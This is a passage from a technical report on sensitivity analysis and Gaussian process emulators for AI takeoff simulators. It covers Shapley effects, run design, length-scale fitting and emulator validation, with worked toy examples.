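The first-order indices add up to more than one, and both total indices are smaller than the first-order ones, so neither column can be read as shares of the variance. Each index can still be interpreted on its own. Learning the distance would remove a third of the variance, because the distance gives information about the gap, but someone who already knew the gap would learn nothing more about takeoff from the distance.

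The last column comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the variance they explain. Write val(u) for the share of variance that disappears when one learns the inputs in a set u. The Shapley effect of input i is

Shi = (1/k) · Σ [val(u with i) − val(u)] / C(k − 1, |u|)

where the sum covers every set u that leaves out i, |u| is the number of inputs in u, and C(k − 1, |u|) is the number of sets of that size. In words, imagine learning the inputs one at a time in a random order. The Shapley effect is the average amount of variance that disappears when input i's turn comes. In the example, the distance removes 0.33 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its effect is 0.17.

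Shapley effects always add up to one. According to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), when the inputs are independent, each input's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction it is part of. In the two-input product, the effects are 0.75 for the gap and 0.25 for the pace.

Whether this is the right answer depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the invented example, the distance gets a sixth of the credit even though it isn't in the formula for takeoff time. A forecaster choosing what to study could accept that, because the distance carries information about the gap. But it would mislead someone asking what would make takeoff slower, because changing the distance without changing the gap wouldn't affect takeoff time. The rule for splitting shared variance is based on a convention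 about fairness rather than on evidence about AI.

There are two simpler ways to handle the dependence between the gap and the training requirement. The analyst can group the two and calculate a single index for the pair, as long as the pair is independent of the other inputs, but that index can't show which of the two matters more. Or the analyst can redefine the inputs, drawing the distance first and then the gap as a fraction of it. If the fraction doesn't depend on the distance, Sobol's method works again, but it gives an index for the fraction, not the gap.

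Shapley effects also take more computation to estimate. Thirty-three inputs form 8.6 billion subsets. According to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), estimating the index of every subset of k inputs by pick-freeze takes 2^k × N model runs. For 33 inputs and N = 1,024, that is almost nine trillion runs. Analysts sample some of the orderings of the inputs instead, and even then they often need an emulator. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Iooss (2017) replaced a slow simulator with a Gaussian process and got precise estimates with a reasonable amount of computation.

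### Using runs that already exist

Pick-freeze needs runs arranged in matching samples, so it can't reuse earlier ones, a drawback noted in *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023). Using it on the Full Takeoff Model would mean ignoring the 10,000 runs Epoch AI has already made.

First-order indices don't require new runs, however. The analyst can plot the 10,000 takeoff durations against one input and fit a smooth curve through the points. The curve estimates E[Y | Xi], the average duration at each value of the input, so the first-order index is the variance of the curve's heights divided by the variance of all the durations. The analyst can repeat this for each input with the same runs.

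Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, estimate each input's sensitivity index without fitting a curve. They sort the runs by the input of interest and pair each run with the next one in the list. Neighbours have nearly the same value of that input and unrelated values of all the others, so each pair is almost a pick-freeze pair but requires no extra runs. In their tests, this method performed better than ordinary pick-freeze even with small samples. In their example, with 99 inputs and a budget of 1,000 runs, pick-freeze has ten runs per index, while the sorting method can use all 1,000 for every index. Their proof of how fast the error shrinks assumes that the output is smooth and bounded, which a takeoff duration may not be.

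Total indices are harder to get this way, because the neighbours would have to match on 32 inputs, and in 10,000 runs no two are close on all of them. But if the inputs are independent, the share of variance due to interactions is one minus the sum of the first-order indices. If that sum is 0.95, interactions account for only 0.05, and there is little reason to do more runs.

An existing sample can also show whether learning an input's value is worth the money, which is a different question from how much variance the input explains. Suppose a funder can back either a quick safety project worth 1.6 units regardless of takeoff time, or a long one whose value equals the takeoff time in the two-input product. The long project is worth 1 on average, so the funder picks the quick one. If the funder could learn the gap before choosing, there would be a one-in-five chance of finding that it is three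 times its mean. The long project would then be worth 3 on average, and the funder would switch. The average value of the funder's choice therefore rises from 1.6 to 1.88, so learning the gap is worth 0.28. Now suppose the pace is either half its mean or one and a half times its mean. Learning the pace would never raise the long project's expected value above 1.5, so the funder would never switch. Learning it is therefore worth nothing, even though its total index is 0.33.

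Regression handles this calculation too. The analyst calculates each option's value in every run, fits a curve of that value against the input for each option, and takes the higher curve at each run's value of the input. The value of learning the input is the average of those maxima minus the value of the best option without the research. Mark Strong, Jeremy Oakley and Alan Brennan developed this approach for health economics, where simulations of medical treatments include costs and benefits. GATE assigns a value to its outcomes but counts only consumption. The analyst would have to supply the payoffs for the other takeoff simulators.

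### When an emulator pays

Neither the AI Futures Model nor Kwa's eight-input model needs an emulator for a single analysis. With 33 inputs and N = 1,024, pick-freeze takes 1,024 × 35 = 35,840 runs of the AI Futures Model. A user of the model's website remarked that it takes about a second to update. If one run takes a second, which is only a rough guess, the analysis takes about ten hours, or about one hour on ten processors, since the runs are independent. Kwa's model is a much simpler program and needs 10,240 runs.

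An emulator would still be quicker. Francom and Nachtsheim suggest that Gaussian processes do well with 10 to 100 runs per input, which for 33 inputs means 330 to 3,300 runs, or an hour at most. But someone has to build and check the emulator, and its errors pass into the sensitivity indices, so it isn't worth using when the simulator itself can finish the analysis overnight.

An emulator has the advantage when runs are scarce. Francom and Nachtsheim used an emulator made of splines, not a Gaussian process, on the ten-input strength model. Trained on 1,000 runs, it gave about the same indices as two million runs of the simulator analysed with FAST, a method that varies each input at its own frequency and looks for those frequencies in the output. Pick-freeze estimates from nearly 1,000 runs were much less certain. The emulator was the most accurate option until tens of thousands of runs were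 available, at which point FAST became more accurate. A budget of 35,840 runs is in that range, but this is only one model, and the crossover could come much earlier or later for a takeoff simulator.

GATE might be a better candidate, since each of its runs is an optimisation over some 800 numbers. The paper on *GATE* gives no running time and says only that the website delivers results "in real time", which suggests seconds. It does mention a slower version. In the current one, a planner who underestimates the returns to research makes a single plan and sticks to it. Epoch AI considered letting the planner start again every year as the surprises came in, but decided against it because of the computing cost. Suppose one plan takes ten seconds and the planner makes 80 of them. A run then takes 13 minutes, and a pick-freeze analysis of 30 inputs takes 303 days. Training a Gaussian process on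 300 to 3,000 runs would take between three days and four weeks. (The ten seconds and the 30 inputs are invented.)

GATE's solver may also fail to converge when inputs take extreme values, and more computing time wouldn't fix this. Pick-freeze compares runs in matched pairs, so each failure spoils a comparison, and the failures cluster in the corners of the input space, where interactions are likely to be strongest. When the solver stops slightly short of the optimum, the formula for the total index squares the error and adds it to the input's estimated effect. An emulator can leave out the failed runs and smooth over small errors, but its predictions in those corners are then guesses based on nearby runs.

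An emulator can also be justified when the simulator is random. In an agent-based model, which simulates many separate companies or governments making decisions, two runs with identical inputs give different results. The randomness acts like an extra input that nobody can hold fixed, and averaging it out takes repeated runs. Running each of the 35,840 runs above fifty times would increase the computing time from ten hours to three weeks.

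Waiting time limits interactive tools. The same user wanted the AI Futures website to respond in about a tenth of a second, and the developers replied that this was hard because a server solves the model. An emulator is small enough to run in the visitor's browser.

For takeoff models, the best reason to use an emulator is probably that forecasters assume very different input distributions, and every index in this section depends on those distributions. If twenty forecasters each wanted their own analysis of the AI Futures Model, pick-freeze would take 200 hours of computing, and more whenever one of them revised their distributions. A single emulator, trained on a few thousand model runs that cover everyone's ranges, could do all twenty analyses in minutes.

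## How is a Gaussian process emulator built?

To build a Gaussian process emulator, the analyst first chooses which inputs to vary and over what ranges. An emulator for twenty forecasters has to be accurate for every input value that any of them considers plausible. The analyst then picks combinations of inputs, runs the simulator on them, and makes an assumption about how smoothly the output changes as the inputs change. A fitting program adjusts that assumption to the results. Two short formulas then give a prediction and its uncertainty for any new combination of inputs.

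Jerome Sacks and three colleagues set out this procedure for computer experiments in 1989. In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan added a second Gaussian process for the difference between the simulator and reality. The analyst fits it to real observations, so it is of little use for AI takeoff, which nobody has observed. The rest of the procedure has changed little. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) applies almost the same steps to the design of a hybrid-electric aircraft and to a simulation of segregation in cities.

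### Inputs and scales

The emulator's inputs are either all the uncertain numbers in the simulator or only those kept after screening. Each input needs a range that covers the values of every forecaster who will use the emulator, because its predictions get much worse outside the range of the simulator runs used to build it.

The analyst also has to choose a scale for each input. Suppose the training requirement could be anywhere from 10^28 to 10^40 operations (an invented range). If the analyst spaced the runs evenly in operations, 99% of them would have a requirement above 10^38. Spacing them evenly on a logarithmic scale avoids this. In *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2008) took logarithms of all four inputs to a model of chemical signalling in yeast for their emulator. The analyst then usually rescales every input to run from 0 to 1.

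Outputs may also need a log transform. Predictive Science Lab's *Example of Gaussian Process Surrogate* emulates a slow simulation of a device that injects drugs under the skin. The simulation has ten inputs and four outputs. Each output has its own emulator, and two of the outputs, including the injection time, are on a log scale.

### Choosing the runs

With two or three inputs, the analyst could run the simulator on a regular grid, but with 33 inputs a grid needs far too many runs. A grid also wastes runs when some inputs turn out not to matter. If only one of the two inputs in a five-by-five grid has any effect, the 25 runs test just five different values of that input.

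Random points avoid that problem but tend to clump. According to *Space-filling Design*, a chapter of Gramacy's textbook, ten random points in a square will quite probably include at least two that are close together, and the second of the pair adds little information.

The usual remedy is a Latin hypercube. For n runs, the analyst divides the range of each input into n equal intervals and places the runs so that each interval contains exactly one run. For example, five runs of the toy model that vary d and g could pair intervals 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of d with intervals 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5 of g, in that order. All five runs then have different values of both inputs, so if one input has no effect, the runs still cover five values of the other.

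The order matters because matching the intervals 1-1, 2-2, 3-3, 4-4 and 5-5 also makes a Latin hypercube, but puts every run on one diagonal and leaves two corners empty. Analysts therefore often look for a maximin design, the Latin hypercube whose two closest runs are as far apart as possible. The closest runs are 1.4 intervals apart on the diagonal and 2.2 apart in the order given above.

A maximin design spreads the runs out, but the emulator's user cares about the fill distance, which is the farthest a new point could be from its nearest run. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025), a review of these designs, connects fill distance to the accuracy of Gaussian processes.

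The other common choice is a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points in which each new point falls in a gap left by the earlier ones. For one input, the list starts 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.375, 0.875. An analyst who wants more runs can continue down the list, whereas adding a few runs to a Latin hypercube usually spoils its even spacing.

### The covariance function and the mean

Before seeing any runs, the analyst has to say how similar the outputs at two different points are likely to be. The covariance function does this. The most common one is the squared exponential, which gives the correlation between the outputs at x and x′ as

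c(x, x′) = exp(−½ · Σ ((xj − x′j) / ℓj)²)

The sum covers all the inputs, and ℓj is the length scale of input j. The correlation between two points is 0.61 when they are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. The output can change quickly with an input whose length scale is short, and hardly changes with one whose length scale is very long.

The squared exponential covariance function assumes an extremely smooth output. When the output is rougher, analysts use a Matérn covariance function or lower the squared exponential's exponent from 2 towards 1.

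The analyst also chooses a mean, which the prediction returns to far from any run. The mean is usually a constant, such as the average output of the runs, but it can be a straight line or another simple trend.

### The two formulas

A Gaussian process treats the outputs at any set of points as a single draw from a multivariate normal distribution, the version of the bell curve for several correlated quantities. Once some of those quantities are known, a standard result gives the distribution of the others. *Gaussian Process Regression*, another chapter of Gramacy's textbook, derives the formulas from it. For a new point x,

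predictive mean: m(x) = μ + rᵀ R⁻¹ (y − μ)

predictive variance: s²(x) = σ² · (1 − rᵀ R⁻¹ r)

Here y is the list of outputs from the n runs, μ is the mean, and σ² is the variance of the output around μ. R is the n-by-n table of correlations between the runs, and r is the list of correlations between the new point and each run.

The product R⁻¹ r is a list of weights, one per run. The prediction is the mean plus a weighted sum of the runs' deviations from the mean. If the weights were just the correlations in r, the information shared by two runs with nearly the same inputs would count twice. Multiplying by R⁻¹ corrects for this.

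The emulator's variance is zero at inputs where the simulator has been run, because a deterministic simulator would return the same output. The variance grows with distance from those inputs and levels off at σ². If the length scales are fixed, the outputs affect the variance only through σ², so the emulator gives the same uncertainty at two points that are equally well surrounded by runs, even if the output is nearly flat around one and steep around the other.

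### Three runs by hand

The three runs behind the earlier parabola, at d = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, are enough to build a simple emulator. It models the natural logarithms of their takeoff times (1,998, 13.8 and 2.0 years), with the average of those logarithms, 3.639, as the mean and a length scale of 0.5. Neighbouring runs then have a correlation of 0.607, and the two end runs 0.135. Solving three linear equations gives the weights for a prediction at d = 0.25.

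| Run | Log of years | Deviation from mean | Correlation with d = 0.25 | Weight | Weight × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = −0.5 | 7.600 | 3.961 | 0.325 | −0.152 | −0.600 |
| d = 0 | 2.626 | −1.013 | 0.882 | 0.675 | −0.684 |
| d = 0.5 | 0.692 | −2.947 | 0.882 | 0.494 | −1.455 |

Adding the entries in the last column to the mean gives 0.900, which converts back from the log scale to 2.5 years, compared with a true value of 3.9 years. The run at −0.5 has a negative weight because a very long takeoff there implies the curve is falling steeply, which lowers the prediction on the other side.

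Since rᵀ R⁻¹ r is 0.982, the variance of the prediction is 1.8% of σ². The estimate of σ² from the three runs is 11.6, using a formula explained below. The standard deviation of the prediction is therefore 0.456 on the log scale, and the range of two standard deviations either way, 1.0 to 6.1 years, contains the true value.

With raw years instead of logarithms, the weights stay the same but the prediction is −304 years, with a range of −662 to 54 years. This range also contains the true value, but the emulator now assigns about 95% probability to a negative takeoff duration, which is impossible.

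### How much the choices matter

The parabola gave 3.6 years, which is closer to the truth than 2.5, but no range. Both the Gaussian process's range and its prediction depend heavily on the analyst's choices. In this table, all four emulators use the same three runs on the log scale:

| Length scale | Mean | Prediction at d = 0.25 | Two-standard-deviation range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | average | 3.6 years | 0.1 to 113 years |
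| 0.5 | average | 2.5 years | 1.0 to 6.1 years |
| 1 | average | 3.2 years | 2.5 to 4.1 years |
| 0.5 | straight line | 4.1 years | 2.7 to 6.2 years |

With a short length scale, the runs give little information about the points between them, so the range is very wide. As the length scale increases, the curve approaches the parabola. A straight-line mean helps here because the logarithm of takeoff time falls fairly steadily as d rises, so the Gaussian process only has to model the bend.

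### Fitting the length scales

Analysts rarely pick length scales by hand. They usually choose the values that maximise the likelihood, meaning the probability density that the model assigns to the results of the runs. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

log L = −½ · (n · log σ² + log |R|), with σ² = (y − μ)ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − μ) / n

The second formula is the estimate of σ² used above. The determinant |R| is 1 when the runs are uncorrelated and approaches zero as the correlations rise. Longer length scales therefore reduce |R|, which raises the likelihood. But if the outputs vary more sharply than a smooth curve would, longer length scales also increase σ², which lowers the likelihood, so the best length scale balances the two effects.

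In the toy example, the likelihood peaks at a length scale of about 0.45. It is still 94% of the maximum at 0.25 and about half the maximum at 1. Three runs therefore can't rule out any of the length scales in the table, although these produce ranges from under two years wide to more than a hundred. An emulator that uses only the best-fitting length scale ignores this uncertainty and will tend to be overconfident when it has few runs.

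Emulating a simulator with 33 inputs means fitting 33 length scales at once, and the search can stop at a local peak. *Comparison of Gaussian process modeling software* (2017) contrasts this with linear regression, where every package gives the same answer for the same data. The choice of Gaussian process software can change the fit, so anyone publishing an emulator should say which package and settings they used.

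### The nugget

Most emulators also include a nugget, a number the analyst adds to the diagonal of R. With a nugget, the emulator does not have to pass exactly through every run. The term comes from mining, where two adjacent samples can differ because one contains a nugget of gold.

If the simulator is random, the nugget represents its noise. Even with a deterministic simulator, a tiny nugget helps the computer invert R when two runs have such similar inputs that their rows in R are almost identical.

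Gramacy and Lee (2010), in *Cases for the nugget in modeling computer experiments*, recommend estimating the nugget from the data even for deterministic simulators. They argue that leaving it out is statistically inefficient and that estimating it can give the emulator better statistical properties. GATE is a good candidate for an estimated nugget because forcing the curve through every run would treat GATE's small optimisation errors as real effects of the inputs. If σ² is 11.6, as in the toy example, a nugget of 0.001 allows a typical error of about 11% in each run.

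A large fitted nugget can also mean that the simulator's output changes too abruptly for the chosen covariance function, in which case the emulator treats real structure as noise.

### How many runs?

A common rule of thumb is ten runs per input, or 330 runs for a model with 33 inputs. Loeppky, Sacks and Welch tested the rule on thousands of random functions drawn from Gaussian processes, with five to twenty inputs. They found that the number of inputs mattered less than what they call total sensitivity, which is the sum of 1/(2ℓj²) over all inputs, with each input rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

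When total sensitivity was 10 or less, ten runs per input kept the average error below 10% of the output's range. At 20 or more, the emulators barely reached that accuracy or missed it. Extra runs also helped less when total sensitivity was higher. At a total sensitivity of 3, doubling the runs roughly halved the error. At 20, with 15 inputs, halving the error took about eight times as many runs. At 40, extra runs were unlikely to reduce the error unless only a few inputs mattered.

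The toy model's one input, with a length scale of 0.5, has a sensitivity of 2. Thirty-three such inputs would have a total sensitivity of 66, far too high for 330 runs to give a good fit. To keep the total at 10, each length scale would have to be about 1.3 times its input's whole range. Takeoff models may be easier to emulate, since their developers found that a few inputs dominate. Loeppky and colleagues describe a seven-input ocean circulation model that needed only 36 runs for a good fit, because three of the inputs had almost no effect.

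An average error of 10% of the range is also a loose standard for takeoff times. In the toy model, the natural logarithm of takeoff time has a range of 6.9, so an error of 10% of the range corresponds to a factor of two in takeoff time. On the raw scale, 10% of the range would be 200 years.

The rule of ten runs per input is only a starting point. Predictive Science Lab trained its ten-input emulator on sets of 50 to 2,000 runs. The uncertainty at a test point was low for all four outputs only above 1,000 runs, ten times the 100 that the rule gives. *Computer Experiments* (Harari, Bingham and colleagues, 2018) replaces the rule with a calculation based on how rough the analyst expects the output to be.

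### Adding runs where they help most

The emulator's uncertainty estimates can help the analyst decide where to run the simulator next. In sequential design, also called adaptive sampling, the analyst starts with a small space-filling design, then repeatedly fits the emulator and runs the simulator where the predictive variance is highest.

In the three-run example, the variance is highest about halfway between neighbouring runs and equal on the two sides. Suppose the analyst runs the simulator at d = −0.25. The emulator predicted 212 years there, with a range of 85 to 528, and the simulator gives 122. After refitting with the new run and the same length scale, the prediction at d = 0.25 rises from 2.5 years to 3.9, which matches the true value, with a range of 2.5 to 6.2 years. The match is partly luck, but the new run also showed that the curve was less bent than the emulator had predicted,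 which improved the prediction on the other side too.

Choosing the point with the highest variance works less well with many inputs. The variance is often greatest in the corners of the input space, and a space with 33 inputs has 8.6 billion corners. Other methods choose the run that would most reduce the average variance over the whole space, which takes more computation.

More runs don't help if the Gaussian process is a poor description of the simulator. Loeppky and colleagues suggest testing for this by drawing random functions from the fitted Gaussian process, emulating them with the same design, and comparing the errors with those for the real simulator. If the real errors are much larger, the problem is probably the Gaussian process and not the number of runs.

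They applied the test to a simulation of Arctic sea ice with 13 inputs. Twelve of the 81 attempted runs had failed to converge, which left 69. For one output, the emulator's worst error was 56% of the output's range, compared with an average of 26% for the random functions. The sea-ice modellers had later increased the number of runs to 157, but the worst error was still 49%. Narrowing the input ranges can help in such cases, but an emulator for forecasters who disagree needs wide ranges.

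### Large designs and many inputs

To fit a Gaussian process exactly, the computer has to invert R, or do an equivalent calculation, every time it tries new length scales. The work grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take a thousand times as long. For example, a computer that does ten billion operations a second needs roughly a second per attempt with 3,300 runs and 20 minutes with 33,000. A search of 200 attempts would take about four minutes with the smaller design and almost three days with the larger. Approximate Gaussian processes can handle much larger designs, often by using only the nearest runs for each prediction.

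A large number of inputs causes a different problem, because any two runs are likely to be far apart. If an input ranges from 0 to 1, the squared difference between two random values averages 1/6. With one input and a length scale of 0.5, points at that average distance have a correlation of 0.72. With 33 such inputs, the squared differences add up and the correlation falls to 0.00002. The existing runs then give almost no information about a new point, and the emulator predicts the mean nearly everywhere. A Gaussian process with 33 inputs works only if most of the length scales are long, so it helps to screen out unimportant inputs first.

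### Other kinds of emulator

The main alternatives differ in how many runs they need and how easily they give sensitivity indices. The table's run counts for Gaussian processes and tree ensembles are based on Francom and Nachtsheim's suggested number of runs per input, for a model with 33 inputs.

| Emulator | Runs for 33 inputs | Uncertainty of each prediction | Sensitivity indices |
|---|---|---|---|
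| Gaussian process | 330 to 3,300 | built in | by sampling the emulator, or partly by formula |
| Polynomial chaos | at least 595 for an ordinary quadratic fit | not built in | from the coefficients |
| Bayesian tree ensemble | 3,300 to 33,000 | built in | by formula for some input distributions |
| Neural network | usually thousands | needs extra methods | by sampling the emulator |

A polynomial chaos expansion writes the output as a sum of polynomials in the inputs. The analyst chooses polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other and have a variance of one under the input distribution, so each term's share of the variance is just its squared coefficient. The product of the gap and the pace is already such a sum. If z1 and z2 are the two inputs after subtracting their means and dividing by their standard deviations, the takeoff time is

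Y = 1 + 1 · z1 + 0.5 · z2 + 0.5 · z1z2

The squared coefficients, leaving out the constant, are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing them by their total, 1.5, gives the same three shares as Sobol's decomposition.

The shortcut depends on the input distribution, so the coefficients for one forecaster don't give the indices for another. The number of terms also grows quickly. With 33 inputs, an expansion has 595 terms up to the second degree and 7,140 up to the third. Methods that keep only the important terms can work with fewer model runs than there are terms in the full expansion. Polynomials also fit poorly when the output jumps suddenly.

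Tree ensembles handle jumps in the output better than Gaussian processes do. Each tree splits the input space into boxes and predicts a constant in each, and the ensemble adds or averages many trees. This makes them less efficient on smooth outputs, where a Gaussian process can predict better from fewer runs. The spline emulator that Francom and Nachtsheim used on their strength model needs about as many runs as Bayesian trees. It also gives the uncertainty of the sensitivity indices, because it produces many plausible fits and the analyst can calculate the indices for each.

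Neural networks are most useful when there are many thousands of runs or when the output is a trajectory instead of a single number. An ordinary network gives no estimate of its uncertainty, so analysts often train several and see how much their predictions differ. Saves and colleagues also mention TabPFN, a transformer-based predictor for tables of data that provides uncertainty estimates.

The emulator with the smallest prediction error may not give good sensitivity indices. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, note that every emulator adds its own assumptions and uncertainty between the inputs and the output. Saves and colleagues warn that equally accurate emulators can rely on the inputs in completely different ways. One precaution that takes little extra computation is to fit two kinds of emulator to the same runs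 and compare how they rank the inputs. The AI Futures Model may be fast enough to supply the few thousand runs that both a Gaussian process and a spline emulator would need. For a slow version of GATE with only a few hundred runs, a Gaussian process is probably the better choice, and a second emulator would be a weaker check.

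## How can one tell whether an emulator is good enough?

A sensitivity analysis that uses an emulator can go wrong in three ways. The emulator's predictions may be far from the simulator's results, its uncertainty estimates may be too small or too large, and its errors may change the ranking of the inputs. An analyst can check for all three with extra simulator runs and by examining the fitted emulator, but these checks don't test whether the simulator represents AI accurately.

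### Does the emulator match the simulator?

Without a nugget, a Gaussian process passes exactly through the runs used to fit it, so checking it against those runs is pointless. The analyst makes new runs, called test runs, and compares them with the emulator's predictions. The usual score is predictivity, or Q², the share of the variance in the test runs that the emulator explains:

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − m)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

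Here y is the simulator's output in a test run, m is the emulator's prediction and ȳ is the average of the test outputs. A perfect emulator has a Q² of 1, one that always predicts the average has a Q² of 0, and a worse one has a negative Q². Marrel, Iooss and colleagues (2008), in *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel*, note that analysts often consider an emulator poor if its Q² is below 0.7.

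If runs take too much computing to set some aside for testing, the analyst can use leave-one-out testing, which predicts each run in turn from all the others. *A Bayesian approach for global sensitivity analysis of (multi-fidelity) computer codes* (Le Gratiet, Cannamela and Iooss, 2013) reports a leave-one-out Q² of 0.83 for a simulation of a pressurised tank with eight inputs, compared with 0.86 on 7,000 separate test runs. With very few runs, leave-one-out testing can be much too pessimistic, because removing a run at the edge forces the emulator to extrapolate. Without its run at d = −0.5, the toy model's three-run emulator predicts 17 years there instead of 1,998.

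Even with a Q² of 0.9, an emulator's typical error is about a third of the output's standard deviation (the square root of 0.1 is 0.32). In the toy model, with g = 1 and d equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, the natural logarithm of takeoff time has a standard deviation of 2.05. The typical error is then 0.65, or a factor of 1.9 in takeoff time.

The score also depends on the range of the test runs. Suppose one forecaster believes d is between −0.1 and 0.1. The output varies much less over that range, so an emulator whose typical error there is still 0.65 has a Q² of −1.6. An emulator shared by twenty forecasters therefore needs a separate score for each forecaster's distribution.

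Q² doesn't show which inputs the missing variance belongs to, either. If an emulator ignores one input and is otherwise perfect, its Q² is one minus that input's total index. An emulator with a Q² of 0.9 could therefore miss the whole effect of an input with a total index of 0.1, and the analyst would report that index as zero. In the toy model, if the growth rate, g, varies between 0.5 and 2, evenly on a log scale, it accounts for about 4% of the variance in log takeoff time, so an otherwise perfect emulator that ignored it would have a Q² of about 0.96. In a model with 33 inputs, most total indices are probably below 0.04.

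Francom and Nachtsheim plot the variance their emulator leaves unexplained beside the interactions in their strength model. Two interactions, which account for 6% and 3% of the variance, stand out. The others are small compared with the unexplained variance.

An average score can also hide large errors in the fastest takeoffs. An emulator of the toy model could be exact when d is negative but double every takeoff time when d is positive. Its Q² in raw years would be 0.9999, because nearly all the variance comes from takeoffs that last for centuries. On the log scale it would be 0.94, which still looks good even though half the predictions are wrong by a factor of two. If fast takeoffs are of interest, it is better to check those test runs separately and report the typical error as a factor, since Q² is hard to interpret within such a narrow group.

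### Are the stated uncertainties right?

A Gaussian process gives each prediction a standard deviation, which test runs can also check. The standardised error of a test run is the simulator's output minus the emulator's prediction, divided by the emulator's standard deviation. If the standard deviations are right, about 95% of these errors are between −2 and 2. Coverage is the share of test runs whose outputs fall inside the emulator's prediction intervals.

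With 50 test runs, an average of 47.5 should fall inside the emulator's 95% intervals, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Suppose only 42 do. If the errors are independent, an emulator with correct uncertainties would get 42 or fewer in about one of every 300 such sets of runs, so the intervals are almost certainly too narrow. If they are too narrow everywhere, the real errors are about 40% larger than the stated ones. But the eight misses may be clustered, for example where d is positive, in which case the intervals are too narrow only there. Plotting the standardised errors against each input would show which is the case.

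The errors are not independent, because an emulator that is too high at one point is usually too high nearby. *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (Bastos and O'Hagan, 2009) therefore simulates how much the coverage of each emulator should vary. For one emulator with 50 test runs, the margin was 1.6 runs, about the same as for independent errors. For another with 25 test runs, it was 1.8 runs, compared with 1.1 for independent errors.

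Coverage can miss errors that are individually ordinary but very unlikely together. At d = −0.25 and d = 0.25, the three-run emulator of the toy model has standardised errors of −1.2 and 1.0. The signs differ because the emulator is exact at d = 0, and a smooth error usually changes sign when it passes through zero. The fitted Gaussian process accordingly gives the two errors a correlation of −0.88. If both errors had been 1.0, each would still be ordinary on its own, but together they would be strong evidence that the emulator was wrong.

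Bastos and O'Hagan measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, the sum of the squared errors after a correction for their correlations:

D = (y − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (y − m)

V is the table of variances and covariances that the emulator gives for the test runs. If these are right, D should be close to the number of test runs. D is 1.5 for the two actual errors, and would be 16 if both errors were 1.0.

In one of Bastos and O'Hagan's examples, an emulator of a two-input function covered 23 of 25 test runs, which is unremarkable, but D was 70. The fitted length scales were too long, so the emulator relied too heavily on nearby runs. Bastos and O'Hagan added the test runs and five others to the design, refitted the emulator and made 30 new test runs. D was still 51 instead of about 30, and the emulator seemed to underestimate the highest outputs.

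Bastos and O'Hagan's other example is a simulator of how plants reflect light, with five inputs. The emulator's intervals contained the simulator's output in only 80 of 100 test runs. The errors varied more where one input was above a certain value, because the simulator behaved differently there. A Gaussian process with a single variance and one set of length scales could not describe both regions. Bastos and O'Hagan took the logarithm of the output, gave the mean a curved trend in that input and moved 50 of the test runs into the training set. The new emulator's intervals contained the output in 47 of the remaining 50. Takeoff simulators may need similar treatment, since the same change in the returns to research can affect the output far more in one region than in another.

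Good coverage isn't enough. An emulator that always predicts the average, with a very wide interval, can cover 95% of the test runs and be useless. An emulator can also be useful despite failing the coverage test, because with thousands of runs its errors may be a fraction of a percent even though its stated uncertainties are smaller still. Bastos and O'Hagan accept that such an emulator may be good enough, depending on its use. It probably would be for ranking inputs. Semenova (2025) argues in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI* that coverage may matter more than the average error for estimating the spread of a forecast.

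### Can emulator error change the ranking?

The simplest way to calculate sensitivity indices from an emulator is to treat its predictions as simulator runs. This gives one number per input, with no indication of how far emulator error has shifted it. *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis of complex models* (Oakley and O'Hagan, 2004) uses the whole Gaussian process instead. Each function drawn from the fitted process has its own indices, so the process gives a distribution for every index.

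Le Gratiet and colleagues calculate that distribution as follows:

1. Draw matching samples of inputs, as for pick-freeze.
2. Draw one function at random from the fitted Gaussian process and take its values at all those inputs.
3. Calculate the index from these values.
4. Resample the inputs with replacement and recalculate the index, a few hundred times. (Statisticians call this a bootstrap.)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several hundred functions.

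The spread between functions is emulator error, which comes from the limited number of simulator runs, and the spread between resamples is Monte Carlo error, which comes from the limited number of inputs drawn in step 1. Drawing more inputs reduces Monte Carlo error and takes little computation, but reducing emulator error takes more simulator runs. Le Gratiet and colleagues compared the two errors on a three-input test function, using 10,000 pairs of inputs. Emulator error was larger when there were few simulator runs, and Monte Carlo error became larger at between 75 and 150 runs, depending on the input. They suggest adding pairs until Monte Carlo error is no longer the larger of the two, although for very small indices this can take an unrealistic number of pairs.

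Le Gratiet and colleagues also criticise Oakley and O'Hagan's formula, which divides the average explained variance by the average total variance. Because an index is a ratio, they calculate the ratio for each function and then average the ratios. In their tests, the older formula tended to underestimate the important indices when the emulator was poor.

Marrel and colleagues checked how often intervals of this kind contain the true index. They used a five-input function with known indices and fitted 100 emulators at each of several design sizes, from 20 to 50 runs. The intervals should have contained the true index 90% of the time.

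| True first-order index | Average estimate | Intervals containing the true index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.716 | 0.734 | 94% |
| 0.179 | 0.157 | 94% |
| 0.024 | 0.024 | 58% |
| 0.007 | 0.016 | 89% |
| 0.0001 | 0.016 | 7% |

The intervals worked for the two important inputs but almost never for the input with practically no effect. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process vary at least slightly with each of its inputs, so every input gets a positive index. An index of 0.016 is tiny, but a takeoff model could have thirty unimportant inputs, and if each got 0.016, together they would seem to explain almost half the variance. This is another reason to screen out unimportant inputs first.

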